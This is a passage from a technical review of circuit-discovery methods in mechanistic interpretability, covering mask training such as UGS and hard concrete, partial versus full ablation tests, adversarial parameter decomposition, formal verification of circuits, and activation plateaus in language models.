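Measuring every edge's effect directly would require separate runs for each one, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges by Li and Janson's count. Importance sampling can estimate all the effects from one shared set of binary runs. It weights each circuit's loss by $1/\theta_k$ if edge $k$ is present and by $-1/(1 - \theta_k)$ if it is absent, then averages. This estimate is correct on average, but Li and Janson found it poor in practice because most of its variance comes from randomly choosing the other edges.

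As a rough example, suppose keeping an edge changes the loss by 0.001, the edge is kept with probability 0.5, and randomly sampling the other edges makes the loss vary by about 0.1. Even after subtracting the average loss, each sample's estimate of the effect has noise of about 0.2, so averaging the noise down to the size of the effect takes about 40,000 samples.

Blends come in at this point, as a way to measure the effect with less noise. Let $\mathcal{L}(x, C, z_k = u)$ be the loss when edge $k$ has mask $u$ and every other edge follows the binary circuit $C$. Applying the path argument to edge $k$ gives

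$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_k} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,C \sim \theta,\,u \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial u}\,\mathcal{L}(x, C, z_k = u)\right]$$

This is exact, but it covers only one edge per run. UGS is faster because it makes a random set of edges fractional in the same run and takes all their gradients at once, which gives an approximation. Li and Janson justify the approximation by arguing that the edges should interfere little with each other's gradients if the set is small enough.

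One training step works as follows:

1. Compute each edge's probability as $\theta = \text{sigmoid}(\tilde\theta)$, where $\tilde\theta$ is the trainable parameter. It starts at 1 for every edge, which makes $\theta$ about 0.73.
2. For every run in the batch, draw a mask for each edge. With probability $w = \theta(1 - \theta)$, the mask is uniform between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is 1 with probability $\theta - w/2$ or 0 with probability $1 - \theta - w/2$.
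3. Remove any edge that no longer lies on a path from the input to the output.
4. Run the network and compute the gradient of the loss for all fractional masks.
5. For each edge, average the gradients from the runs in which its mask was fractional, add the gradient of the sparsity penalty, and adjust $\tilde\theta$.

A batch usually has 60 runs, with twelve sets of masks for each of five prompts. At $\theta = 0.5$, UGS makes an edge fractional in 25% of draws, compared with about two thirds for a hard concrete mask at $\log \alpha = 0$ and the usual temperature. At $\theta = 0.95$, the UGS figure falls below 5%. Making an edge fractional more often gives a steadier estimate for that edge but disturbs the estimates for the others. Li and Janson derived the UGS probability, $\theta(1 - \theta)$, from this trade-off under simplifying assumptions.

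At the start of training, when every $\theta$ is 0.73, about 20% of the masks are fractional, or roughly 6,400 edges in the same run. The approximation becomes safer as training moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

### UGS against hard concrete sampling

On indirect-object prompts with corrupted replacements, Li and Janson found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220. It has 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit of comparable divergence, and its divergence is 48% lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of similar size. These scores come from binary circuits, so they do not depend on how faithful any blended run was. Random circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average divergence of 4.26, while a UGS circuit in that size range had 0.19.

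ACDC uses no gradients, so beating it is little evidence about blends in particular. The comparison with hard concrete sampling is more informative because both methods use gradients from fractional masks. UGS gave lower divergence at any given circuit size for all four kinds of replacement that Li and Janson tried. This held for indirect objects and for a second task, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Edge Pruning did not outperform their hard concrete baseline in the two settings they compared, which suggests the baseline was not weak.

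UGS also pushed all but a handful of parameters to strongly positive or strongly negative values, and the choice of threshold hardly mattered. With hard concrete sampling, many parameters were still near zero after 10,000 batches. Li and Janson set the threshold at 0.5 and observed that including edges with parameters between −1 and 0.5 generally made no difference to performance.

They explain the success of hard concrete sampling as a loose version of the path argument, because it also collects gradients at random points between 0 and 1. But it weights those points unevenly, so the weighted average no longer equals the difference between keeping the edge and removing it. When the gradient passes back to $\log \alpha$, the slope at a given $z$ is weighted in proportion to $u(1 - u)$, where $u$ is the noise value that produces that $z$. With $\beta = 2/3$ and $\log \alpha = 0$, a slope at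 the midpoint counts about 1.8 times as much as one near either end. At $\log \alpha = 3$, a slope near $z = 1$ counts about 16 times as much as one near $z = 0$.

The two-ReLU bump shows the effect of uneven weighting. At $\log \alpha = 3$, there is more weight on the half of the path where the score falls as $z$ rises, so training lowers $\log \alpha$. At $\log \alpha = -3$, there is more weight on the other half, so training raises it. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the parameter settles at zero, between keeping and removing the edge. Under uniform sampling, the two halves cancel, and the penalty alone removes the edge. Uneven weighting may be one reason so many hard concrete parameters stay near zero, though a parameter could also move slowly because its edge has little effect on the loss.

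### Searches that only run binary circuits

If blends are only a means, it should be possible to replace them, and two methods do so during the forward pass. The first is DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, use to select both edges and individual weights. For each mask they draw a score $s$ between 0 and 1, much as in the hard concrete distribution but without the stretching and clipping. They then compute

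$$m = \left[\mathbb{1}(s > 0.5) - s\right]_{\text{detach}} + s$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(s > 0.5)$ is 1 if $s$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "detach" means that the software treats the bracket as a constant when computing gradients. With $s = 0.7$, the bracket is 0.3 and $m = 1$. This method, called the straight-through estimator, therefore runs the network with the edge fully present but passes the gradient back as though the mask were $s$.

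Yu and colleagues replace removed activations with zeros. Their edge-only circuit for identifying indirect objects kept 2.97% of the edges and predicted the right name on every test prompt. An ACDC circuit with 2.45% of the edges scored 51.6%, which is about chance. The test puts ACDC at a disadvantage because ACDC selected its edges using corrupted activations rather than zeros.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use a simpler rule. They train small transformers on Python code with nearly all weights set to zero, then look for the few nodes (single neurons or channels) that a task needs. Each node has a parameter between −1 and 1, which a step function turns into a mask of 0 or 1 with no random draw. Removed nodes take their average activation. Because the step function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it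 is undefined, Gao and colleagues substitute the slope of a sigmoid when computing gradients. They also tried hard concrete masks for this pruning but could not get better results than with their own method.

Even with binary masks throughout, their search can end with a circuit that it did not train. After training, a bisection search looks for the number of nodes at which the circuit exactly reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, and this number sometimes differs a lot from the number at the end of training. They then rescale and shift the output scores because the pruned models are often badly calibrated, though they say it's unclear whether this is justified in general.

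These methods never run the network on a blend, but their gradients are biased. The gradient at a mask of 1 describes the effect of weakening the edge slightly, say to 99.9%, which may have little to do with the effect of removing it. Suppose the loss is 1 for $z$ below 0.4, falls steadily to 0 at $z = 0.6$, and stays there. Removing the edge raises the loss by 1, but the slope is zero at both ends. Neither DiscoGP nor the step-function method therefore gets a gradient that favors keeping the edge, and the sparsity penalty removes it. Sampling $z$ uniformly gives a slope of −5 in a fifth of draws and 0 in the rest, which averages to the correct −1.

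Attention could plausibly behave like this, because the softmax's output barely changes with its inputs when one position dominates. In such cases, the middle of the path contains information that the ends lack. This is perhaps the best argument for running a network on blends even if nobody wants to interpret the blends themselves.

### Interactions between edges

The path argument is exact for one edge when all the others are binary. With several fractional edges, the result can depend on what the network does in the middle, even on average. Compare the earlier unit with

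$$\text{output} = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1.5)$$

Both units output 1 when both edges are present and 0 in every other binary circuit. If the second edge has a probability of 0.5, keeping the first raises the average output by 0.5. But if the second edge's mask is uniform between 0 and 1, the average gradient for the first is 0.25. UGS makes the second edge fractional in a quarter of draws, so its estimate is about 0.44. The error is small for two edges, but for the thousands of fractional edges in early training, Li and Janson rely on good results rather than a bound on the error.

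Even exact gradients would not guarantee the best circuit. Suppose a task needs both of two edges, and the loss is

$$1 - \theta_1\theta_2 + 0.2(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$$

Keeping both edges gives 0.4, and removing both gives 1. If both probabilities start at 0.1, however, each edge is present too rarely to make the other useful. Each gradient is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so gradient descent lowers both probabilities to 0. Starting at 0.73, as UGS does, leads to the right circuit here. Stopping at a fraction has no advantage when the search averages over sampled circuits, but the search can still end at the wrong binary circuit.

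*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), an independent benchmark, gives an idea of how much this matters. It scores each method by how far the logit differences of its binary circuits are from the full model's, at circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. A score of 0 is perfect, and random circuits score around 0.7. The table shows four methods. Exact one-edge patching measures the effect of removing each edge alone from the full model. The attribution method uses integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between the clean and corrupted inputs.

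| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact one-edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Path-averaged attribution | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The failures of exact patching on Qwen suggest that the effect of removing one edge from an intact model can be a poor predictor of the effect of removing thousands. They may also reflect the smaller number of examples Mueller and colleagues had to use because the method is slow. UGS measures each edge together with randomly chosen others and avoids the worst of these failures, but it does no better than path-averaged attribution and needed too much memory to run on the benchmark's two larger models.

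Later results on the same benchmark support the same conclusion. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that used path-averaged attribution scores as the starting values of $\log \alpha$ in Edge Pruning. On a private test set, it scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.07 in the three settings above, against 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08 for the attribution scores alone. Mask training does find good binary circuits, as its defenders say, but on this measure it adds little to the attribution scores, which take less compute.

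### When many binary circuits pass

If blends are only a means of finding a binary circuit, everything depends on the final test of that circuit. Very different circuits can pass such a test, so a crude search could do lasting harm rather than just waste time. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a DiscoGP-style search twice on GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task, penalizing the second run for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time, and removing either one reduced the rest of the model to about chance.

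Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the pruning method of Gao and colleagues and found that a circuit can pass the method's test while computing something the model does not. Drori invented a task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

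Another of Drori's tests used sentences with two names, where the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name worked equally well. Drori pruned the same model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun 81% probability on average in these cases, so it can't have been using the shortcut. Drori replaced removed activations with zeros and suspects that replacing them with averages would have given more faithful circuits.

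Blended forward passes can't have caused these results, because Drori, like Chen and colleagues, ran only binary circuits during the search. But the results weaken the claim that it doesn't matter how a binary circuit is found. When many circuits pass the final test, the one a researcher ends up interpreting depends on the starting point and the gradients, including any errors that blends or substitute slopes introduced.

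## The case that partial ablation is a stricter test than full ablation

Very different circuits can pass the usual faithfulness test, partly because it checks only one setting of the masks, 1 inside the circuit and 0 outside it. Some researchers want to check many more settings. They argue that if a part of the model is irrelevant on some input, ablating it halfway, or ablating it while its neighbours stay, should not change the output either. They would therefore use fractional states to test circuits as well as to find them.

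### Two components that cancel

Suppose component A adds 2 to the score of the right answer and component B subtracts 2. With masks $a$ and $b$, the two components change the score by $2a - 2b$.

| Mask on A | Mask on B | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |

Full ablation compares only the first two rows, so both components appear irrelevant. The last two rows show that removing just one of them changes the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair like this to explain the need for a stricter criterion. It counts both components as important on that input and requires every subset of components that contains the important ones to reproduce the model's output.

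The last row uses only whole masks, so trying more combinations of them is enough to expose this pair. Fractional masks add information only when the output changes nonlinearly with a mask, as in the earlier bump made from two ReLUs.

### Sampling masks between g and 1

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned the requirement into a training method. It works on a model's weights, and it learns the parts as well as their importance. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

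$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

The vector $V_c$ reads a single number from the incoming activation, and $U_c$ writes that number out along one direction. A small trained network then gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1, which changes from input to input. One training step goes like this:

1. Compute $g$ for every subcomponent on the current input.
2. Draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and set its mask to $m = g + (1 - g)\,r$.
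3. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add the results into new weight matrices, and run the model with them.
4. Penalize any difference from the original model's output, any importance above 0, and any gap between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights.

The importance is therefore the lowest value the mask may take. At $g = 1$, the subcomponent always stays whole; at $g = 0.95$, the method may remove up to 5% of it; and at $g = 0$, it may remove any amount. In Edge Pruning, a mask of 0.7 means the model runs with 70% of an edge, whereas an importance of 0.7 is a claim that every mask value from 0.7 to 1 would give the same output.

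That claim covers infinitely many combinations of masks, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample masks uniformly and rely on training to cover the whole range. The penalty on $g$ is needed for the same reason as Edge Pruning's sparsity penalty. Edge Pruning also draws random masks, but by the end of training the draws for a discarded edge are mostly exactly 0, so the method never establishes whether restoring part of that edge would do harm.

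The evidence that the method finds the right parts comes from toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. One model compresses five input features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Its mechanisms should be the five columns of its weight matrix. Given 20 subcomponents, the method used five, which pointed in the same directions as the columns (a cosine similarity of 1.000) and had 99.3% of the columns' length on average. The other 15 shrank to nearly zero.

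More than one set of importances can pass the test. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce the output, so that the output is $\min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the components' masks. Importances of 1 and 0 pass because one component stays whole, whatever value the other takes. Importances of 0.5 and 0.5 also pass because any permitted masks add up to at least 1. Which solution is preferred depends on the penalty, the sum of $g^p$ over the importances $g$. At $p = 2$, the penalty is 0.5 for sharing and 1 for choosing one component. At $p = 0.4$, it is about 1.52 for sharing and still 1 for choosing one. The 2026 method lowers $p$ from 2 to 0.4 during training, which would eventually favour a single component, but it could keep either one.

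### Choosing the masks that do the most damage

Random sampling tests only the average case, but the requirement applies to every permitted mask. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they could find permitted masks that made the model's output worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition, therefore adds a second set of masks. It adjusts the random numbers $r$ by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible, while keeping every mask between $g$ and 1. Training then changes the subcomponents and importances to reduce the error these masks cause. The random masks remain in the loss with equal weight, mainly to stop training from stalling early on.

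One reason for this strictness is that a decomposition can pass a full-ablation test without describing the model at all. Suppose a decomposition had one component for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and counts as important only there. Removing all the other components would leave the output perfect, but the decomposition would be only a lookup table. Under the stricter test, components built for other texts may return in any combination, which would generally spoil the output. Bushnaq and colleagues note that training directly on rounded importances, or on the importances used as masks, could easily give them almost perfect scores that meant little.

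Their second reason is that they want to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set does so on a second text, the union of the two sets should work on both. A test that only removes everything outside a single set doesn't check this.

They see the same weakness in older methods that learn a mask and apply it directly, including Cao and colleagues' method for finding subnetworks in BERT. They think it "very unlikely" that such masks would survive adversarial partial ablation, so they doubt that the resulting subnetworks are faithful. They infer this from how those methods train and give no measurement for it.

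Transcoders provide some evidence that testing under one condition makes overfitting more likely. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP using a few active features at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the model's final output while each one received activations from the unmodified model. Replacing all four MLPs under that same condition raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18. When each transcoder instead received activations that already contained the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. The adversarial decomposition raised the loss more than the best transcoders did under the transcoders' training condition, but its increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 under all three conditions tried.

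### A language model under each kind of mask

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 had an importance above 0 at each position in a text. The table gives the model's next-token prediction loss under different masks. The last column shows how much of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached that loss.

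| Masks | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent whole | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random, between $g$ and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Rounded: 1 if $g > 0$, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Rounded: 1 if $g > 0.1$, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Rounded: 1 if $g > 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8% |

This doesn't by itself show that fractional states suit the model better than binary ones, because random masks do better partly by keeping more of the model. A subcomponent with zero importance gets a random mask that averages 0.5, so about half of the supposedly irrelevant material remains, while rounding removes all of it. A fairer binary comparison would keep a random half of the unimportant subcomponents whole. Random masks also have an advantage because the decomposition was trained on them and never directly on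 rounded ones.

The row for importances used as masks gives a better reason not to treat a fraction as a preferred operating point. Each subcomponent's mask is at its lowest permitted value, and the loss is higher than when every nonzero importance is raised to 1. Rounding at 0.5 gives an even higher loss, but it sets some masks below their permitted minimum. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.4 gets a mask of 0, although that importance only means that the mask can go down to 0.4.

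Adversarial masks do far more damage. The more steps the optimizer takes, the higher the KL divergence from the original model:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Although the adversary can only weaken parts that the method has marked as less than fully important, the masked model does much worse than this at 160 steps, so the decomposition fails the requirement.

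The strict test also leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts, the best-matching output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. They suspect that many equally faithful decompositions may exist.

### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues think they can make the decomposition considerably more robust, but they don't want complete robustness. Their reason involves superposition, in which a layer holds more circuits than it has neurons. Circuits the model isn't using on a given input still add a little noise, which is harmless because it mostly cancels.

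Suppose 500 unused circuits each add 0.01 of noise to a score and another 500 each subtract 0.01, so the total is 0. Independent random masks typically move the total by about 0.09, but an adversary can raise it to 5 by removing all the negative contributions and keeping all the positive ones. Requiring complete robustness to such an adversary would force the method to call many of these circuits important, even though each one hardly matters.

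As a compromise, they make the adversary use the same random numbers $r$ for every text in a batch during evaluation, so it can't tune them to the noise in any single text. A choice of $r$ that damages the output on many texts at once is more likely to exploit a systematic error in the decomposition. The figures in the table above come from this restricted version, with 128 texts per batch.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations someone would actually perform. A person who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology and want other subjects to be unaffected. That mask is unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text by chance. They also concede that the unused circuits are slightly involved in the computation, but they usually consider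 leaving them out worthwhile because the description is shorter and still almost always accurate.

### Scaling towards zero is a different operation

These experiments scale weights towards zero rather than mixing clean and corrupted activations. For a single subcomponent, this is like a blend whose replacement value is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it an advantage of working on weights that they don't have to choose a replacement activation. Zero also has a clear meaning here, because the subcomponents add up to the model's weights and a mask of 0 removes one from the sum.

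The choice affects which parts look relevant. Take two components, one that contributes 5 on every prompt and one that responds only to a name in the corrupted prompt:

| Clean contribution | Corrupted contribution | Scaled by $z$ | Blended at $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5z$ | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | $3(1 - z)$ |

Scaling can make the first component look important and the second irrelevant, while blending can do the reverse, so the losses above don't predict how a model would behave on clean-corrupted blends.

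The principle carries over. A strict test of a circuit would set the mask on each edge outside it to any value between 0 and 1, chosen at random or by an adversary, and require the output to stay the same.

### When only a fraction fails

One objection is that failure at a fractional mask may reflect an unnatural model state rather than the weakening of a relevant component. This is less of a concern for truly unused components when the test scales weights. If the current activation's dot product with $V_c$ is 0, the subcomponent contributes nothing, so multiplying it by any fraction does not change the model's state. A failure therefore means that at least one of the weakened components was contributing on that input. Blending clean and corrupted activations does not guarantee this, because an edge that contributes 0 on the clean prompt may contribute something on the corrupted one.

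But a component can affect the output without the model relying on it. In the two-ReLU example, the output is the same whether the edge is present or absent and changes only when the edge is partially ablated. Someone applying the stricter test would call the edge important, while a critic would attribute the change to a hidden pathway and call it a case of what Grant and colleagues term pernicious divergence. The critic seems right if the question is which parts the model uses on real inputs, since real inputs may never cause that change.

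Rerunning the adversary with masks of only 0 and 1 can separate the cases. If it still finds a damaging combination, the failure doesn't depend on fractional values, although mixing whole components can also produce an unnatural state. The failure persists for the cancelling pair but disappears for the bump. When the output is a linear function of the masks, the largest error occurs at some combination of 0s and 1s, so a binary adversary is just as strict as a fractional one.

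Gao and colleagues describe another check, causal scrubbing, which requires an irrelevant node to work equally well with any value it takes on the training data. Each replacement is a value the node really produces, though the combination may still be unnatural. This can expose a cancelling pair if the two components' contributions vary and their values come from different texts. It would miss a pair that always contributes exactly 2 and −2, which scaling would catch. Gao and colleagues use averages instead. They accept that this is a weaker standard but argue that it loses little faithfulness.

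Passing a fractional test is easier to interpret than failing one. If the output stays the same across the whole range, the tester can conclude that the masked parts weren't needed, whether or not the intermediate states were natural.

### Certifying a continuous range

Sampling and adversarial search can both miss a bad combination. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2026) instead uses a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that an output stays within set bounds for every input in a continuous range. The method starts with the whole model and removes parts one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full model's.

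The method gives two kinds of guarantee. The first covers changes to the circuit's input while the replacement values stay fixed. The second covers changes to the replacement activations while the input stays fixed, but only activations that the full model produces on slightly altered versions of the same image. For the second kind, the verifier links two copies of the network. One runs on the altered image, and the other runs the circuit on the original image, taking the activations of all excluded parts from the first copy.

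The experiments used four small vision models, the largest with 72 convolutional filters to choose from. For comparison, the search also produced circuits by testing only zeros or only averages as replacements, and the verifier checked those circuits over the continuous range.

| Task | Robust, zero replacement | Robust, average replacement | Circuit size: zero, average, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
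| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 33% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 58% | 56% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 38% | 41% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 57% | 63% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 |

The certified circuits are 100% robust by construction. They are also about the same size as the others, so the guarantee doesn't require keeping much more of the model. However, finding each one took about 90 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary searches. The verifier also timed out on 31% of the CIFAR-10 checks, and the percentages exclude those cases.

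For the input guarantee, circuits found by testing only sample images were robust in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the task. Certified circuits were again robust in 100% of cases, but were slightly larger.

The results depend heavily on the width of the range. On handwritten digits, 87% of the zero-replacement circuits were robust when each pixel could change by 0.005. At 0.05, only about 1% were robust, and the average certified circuit had grown from 11 neurons to 23.

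These ranges usually exclude clean-corrupted blends. As an image changes gradually, the activations need not follow a straight line between their starting and ending values. In a ReLU network, the path is straight as long as no unit switches on or off, and there the certificate would cover blends that use the same fraction for every excluded part. But two prompts with different names are much further apart than two nearly identical images, and Edge Pruning gives each edge its own fraction. Current verifiers also can't handle large modern models.

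*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also proves a result close to the requirement that every larger subset should work. Adding parts to a certified circuit can't break it if both guarantees hold, the replacement range includes the input range, and the model can produce any combination of activations from different inputs in the replacement range. The last condition is demanding because later activations normally depend on earlier ones.

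Without such a condition, the smallest faithful circuit may leave out a cancelling pair. In the paper's example, each part outputs 0 or 1, and the result is 1 when an odd number of parts output 1. One part outputs the answer, and two others output copies of the same irrelevant input, so they cancel. The smallest circuit contains only the first part. That circuit fails the stricter standard of Bushnaq and colleagues because restoring just one of the copies changes the result.

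*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies that whether a part is included in the circuit won't change if someone adds, removes or replaces a limited number of the examples used to find the circuit. This makes the choice of circuit more stable, but it doesn't guarantee anything about fractional activations.

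## What models compute between two real activations

An adversary or a verifier can find out whether any mask in a range changes the output, but not how the output changes across the range. Researchers have found that, depending on the conditions, the output can change gradually along the line from a clean activation to a corrupted one, stay nearly constant and then jump, or become something that neither prompt produces.

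### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran pairs of prompts through two families of language models, Qwen2 and OLMo, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token, which gave an activation $A$ for one prompt and $B$ for the other. Then they ran the first prompt again with $A + \alpha(B - A)$ in place of $A$, for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the residual stream after the last layer had moved:

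$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert$$

Here $F$ stands for all the remaining layers. In terms of masks, $\alpha = 1 - z$, with one mask for the whole vector.

One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". For this pair and two others like it, $d$ stayed low at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. But for a pair of sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", $d$ rose in a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that training divides the residual stream into stable regions where small changes barely affect the output. Dissimilar prompts fall in different regions, and similar ones probably share a region.

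The same experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books produced a median curve with the same flat-jump-flat shape, which was sharper in larger models. The curves were close to straight in randomly initialized models and sharpened during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the jump. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma models didn't. In the unrelated pairs, all the earlier tokens still come from the first prompt, so even $\alpha = 1$ is a mixture of two runs. When two prompts differ only in the last token, $\alpha = 1$ is an ordinary run on the second prompt.

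The flat stretch around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described such plateaus a little earlier, in their *Interim research report* on GPT-2 Small. They rotated early-layer activations in random directions and found that the output barely changed until about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately. They warned that the explanation might be trivial, with GPT-2 just behaving oddly away from its usual activations.

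Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested the closest match to a soft mask's blend in an appendix to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They moved from one real activation to another in 100 equal steps, so step 30 is 70% of the first and 30% of the second. The steepest change came at step 52 on average, and usually between steps 30 and 70. They suggest that the model treats the smaller share as noise before this change. If so, a blend with $z$ above 0.7 acts roughly like the clean activation and one with $z$ below 0.3 like the corrupted one. But the distance rose steadily even in the early steps, at a slope that varied between prompts.

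Giglemiani and colleagues also found that KL divergence, the usual loss in mask training, can produce a plateau by itself. It gave a step-like curve even when they changed the activation just before the final conversion to word scores, where no layers remain to correct anything. A small calculation shows why. Suppose only two answers are possible and the logit difference falls in a straight line from 3 to −3 as $z$ goes from 1 to 0:

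| $z$ | Logit difference | KL divergence from the clean output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −3 | 2.72 |

The first tenth of the path produces less than half a percent of the final divergence. The divergence is at its minimum at the full model, so its slope there is exactly zero. A flat loss near $z = 1$ is therefore weak evidence that the network is correcting anything. Janiak and colleagues' results don't depend on this effect, because they measured distances between activations.

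### When the change is gradual

Circuit discovery usually compares prompts that differ in a word or two, but even prompts this similar can fall in different stable regions. Another of Janiak and colleagues' dissimilar pairs was "And then she picked up the phone to call her" and the same sentence ending in "him". The most likely next token is "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. Researchers choose corrupted prompts to call for a different answer, so many of their pairs may also cross a boundary.

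Garg and Beck (2026) offer some support for this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They damaged prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words without changing the correct answer, then moved the last token's activation from its clean value towards its damaged one. A quarter of the way along, a linear prediction from the gradient at the clean activation closely matched the actual change in the logit. The prediction got worse further along, especially on prompts where the damage made the model answer wrongly. Its error on those prompts was about twice as large as on the others at a quarter of the way, and about four times as large at the end.

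Garg and Beck attribute the growing ratio to curvature. But if the error came only from a constant second derivative, it would grow with the square of the distance in both groups, and the ratio would stay the same. The growing ratio implies a sharper change, which would be consistent with a boundary that only the failed prompts cross. Corrupted prompts in circuit discovery are more like the failed prompts, because they are meant to change the answer.

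### Where plateaus come from

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. Fixing every MLP's output at its average over the path removed the plateaus completely, while doing the same to the attention blocks hardly changed them. A version of the model without layer normalization gave almost identical curves, so plateaus don't require layer normalization's rescaling, which partly repairs a shortened blend. The plateaus became sharper with each layer between interpolation and measurement. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau.

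One theory explains this as error correction. Superposition creates noise, which later layers have to suppress while preserving the model's features. That would make the model less sensitive to changes in arbitrary directions than to changes along its own features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models. At layer 2, they rotated an activation $a$ towards a direction $d$ by an angle $\theta$:

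$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta \; a + \sin\theta \; \lVert a \rVert \, \frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp \rVert}$$

The vector $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$, so the activation's length never changes. They measured the response at the second-to-last layer and recorded the angle at which it crossed a threshold. Then they did the same for mixtures of two directions and fitted an exponent $p$ to the displacements $x$ and $y$ along the two directions at the crossing:

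$$\left(\frac{x}{x_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{y}{y_1}\right)^p = 1$$

Here $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the displacements needed to cross the threshold along each direction alone. Once each direction is rescaled by its sensitivity, a mixture needs the same displacement as a single direction if $p = 2$, and a larger one if $p > 2$. The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

| Kind of direction | Mean $p$ | Median $p$ |
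|---|---|---|
| Average difference between matched prompts ("He ran home", "She ran home") | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen to maximize the later response | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |

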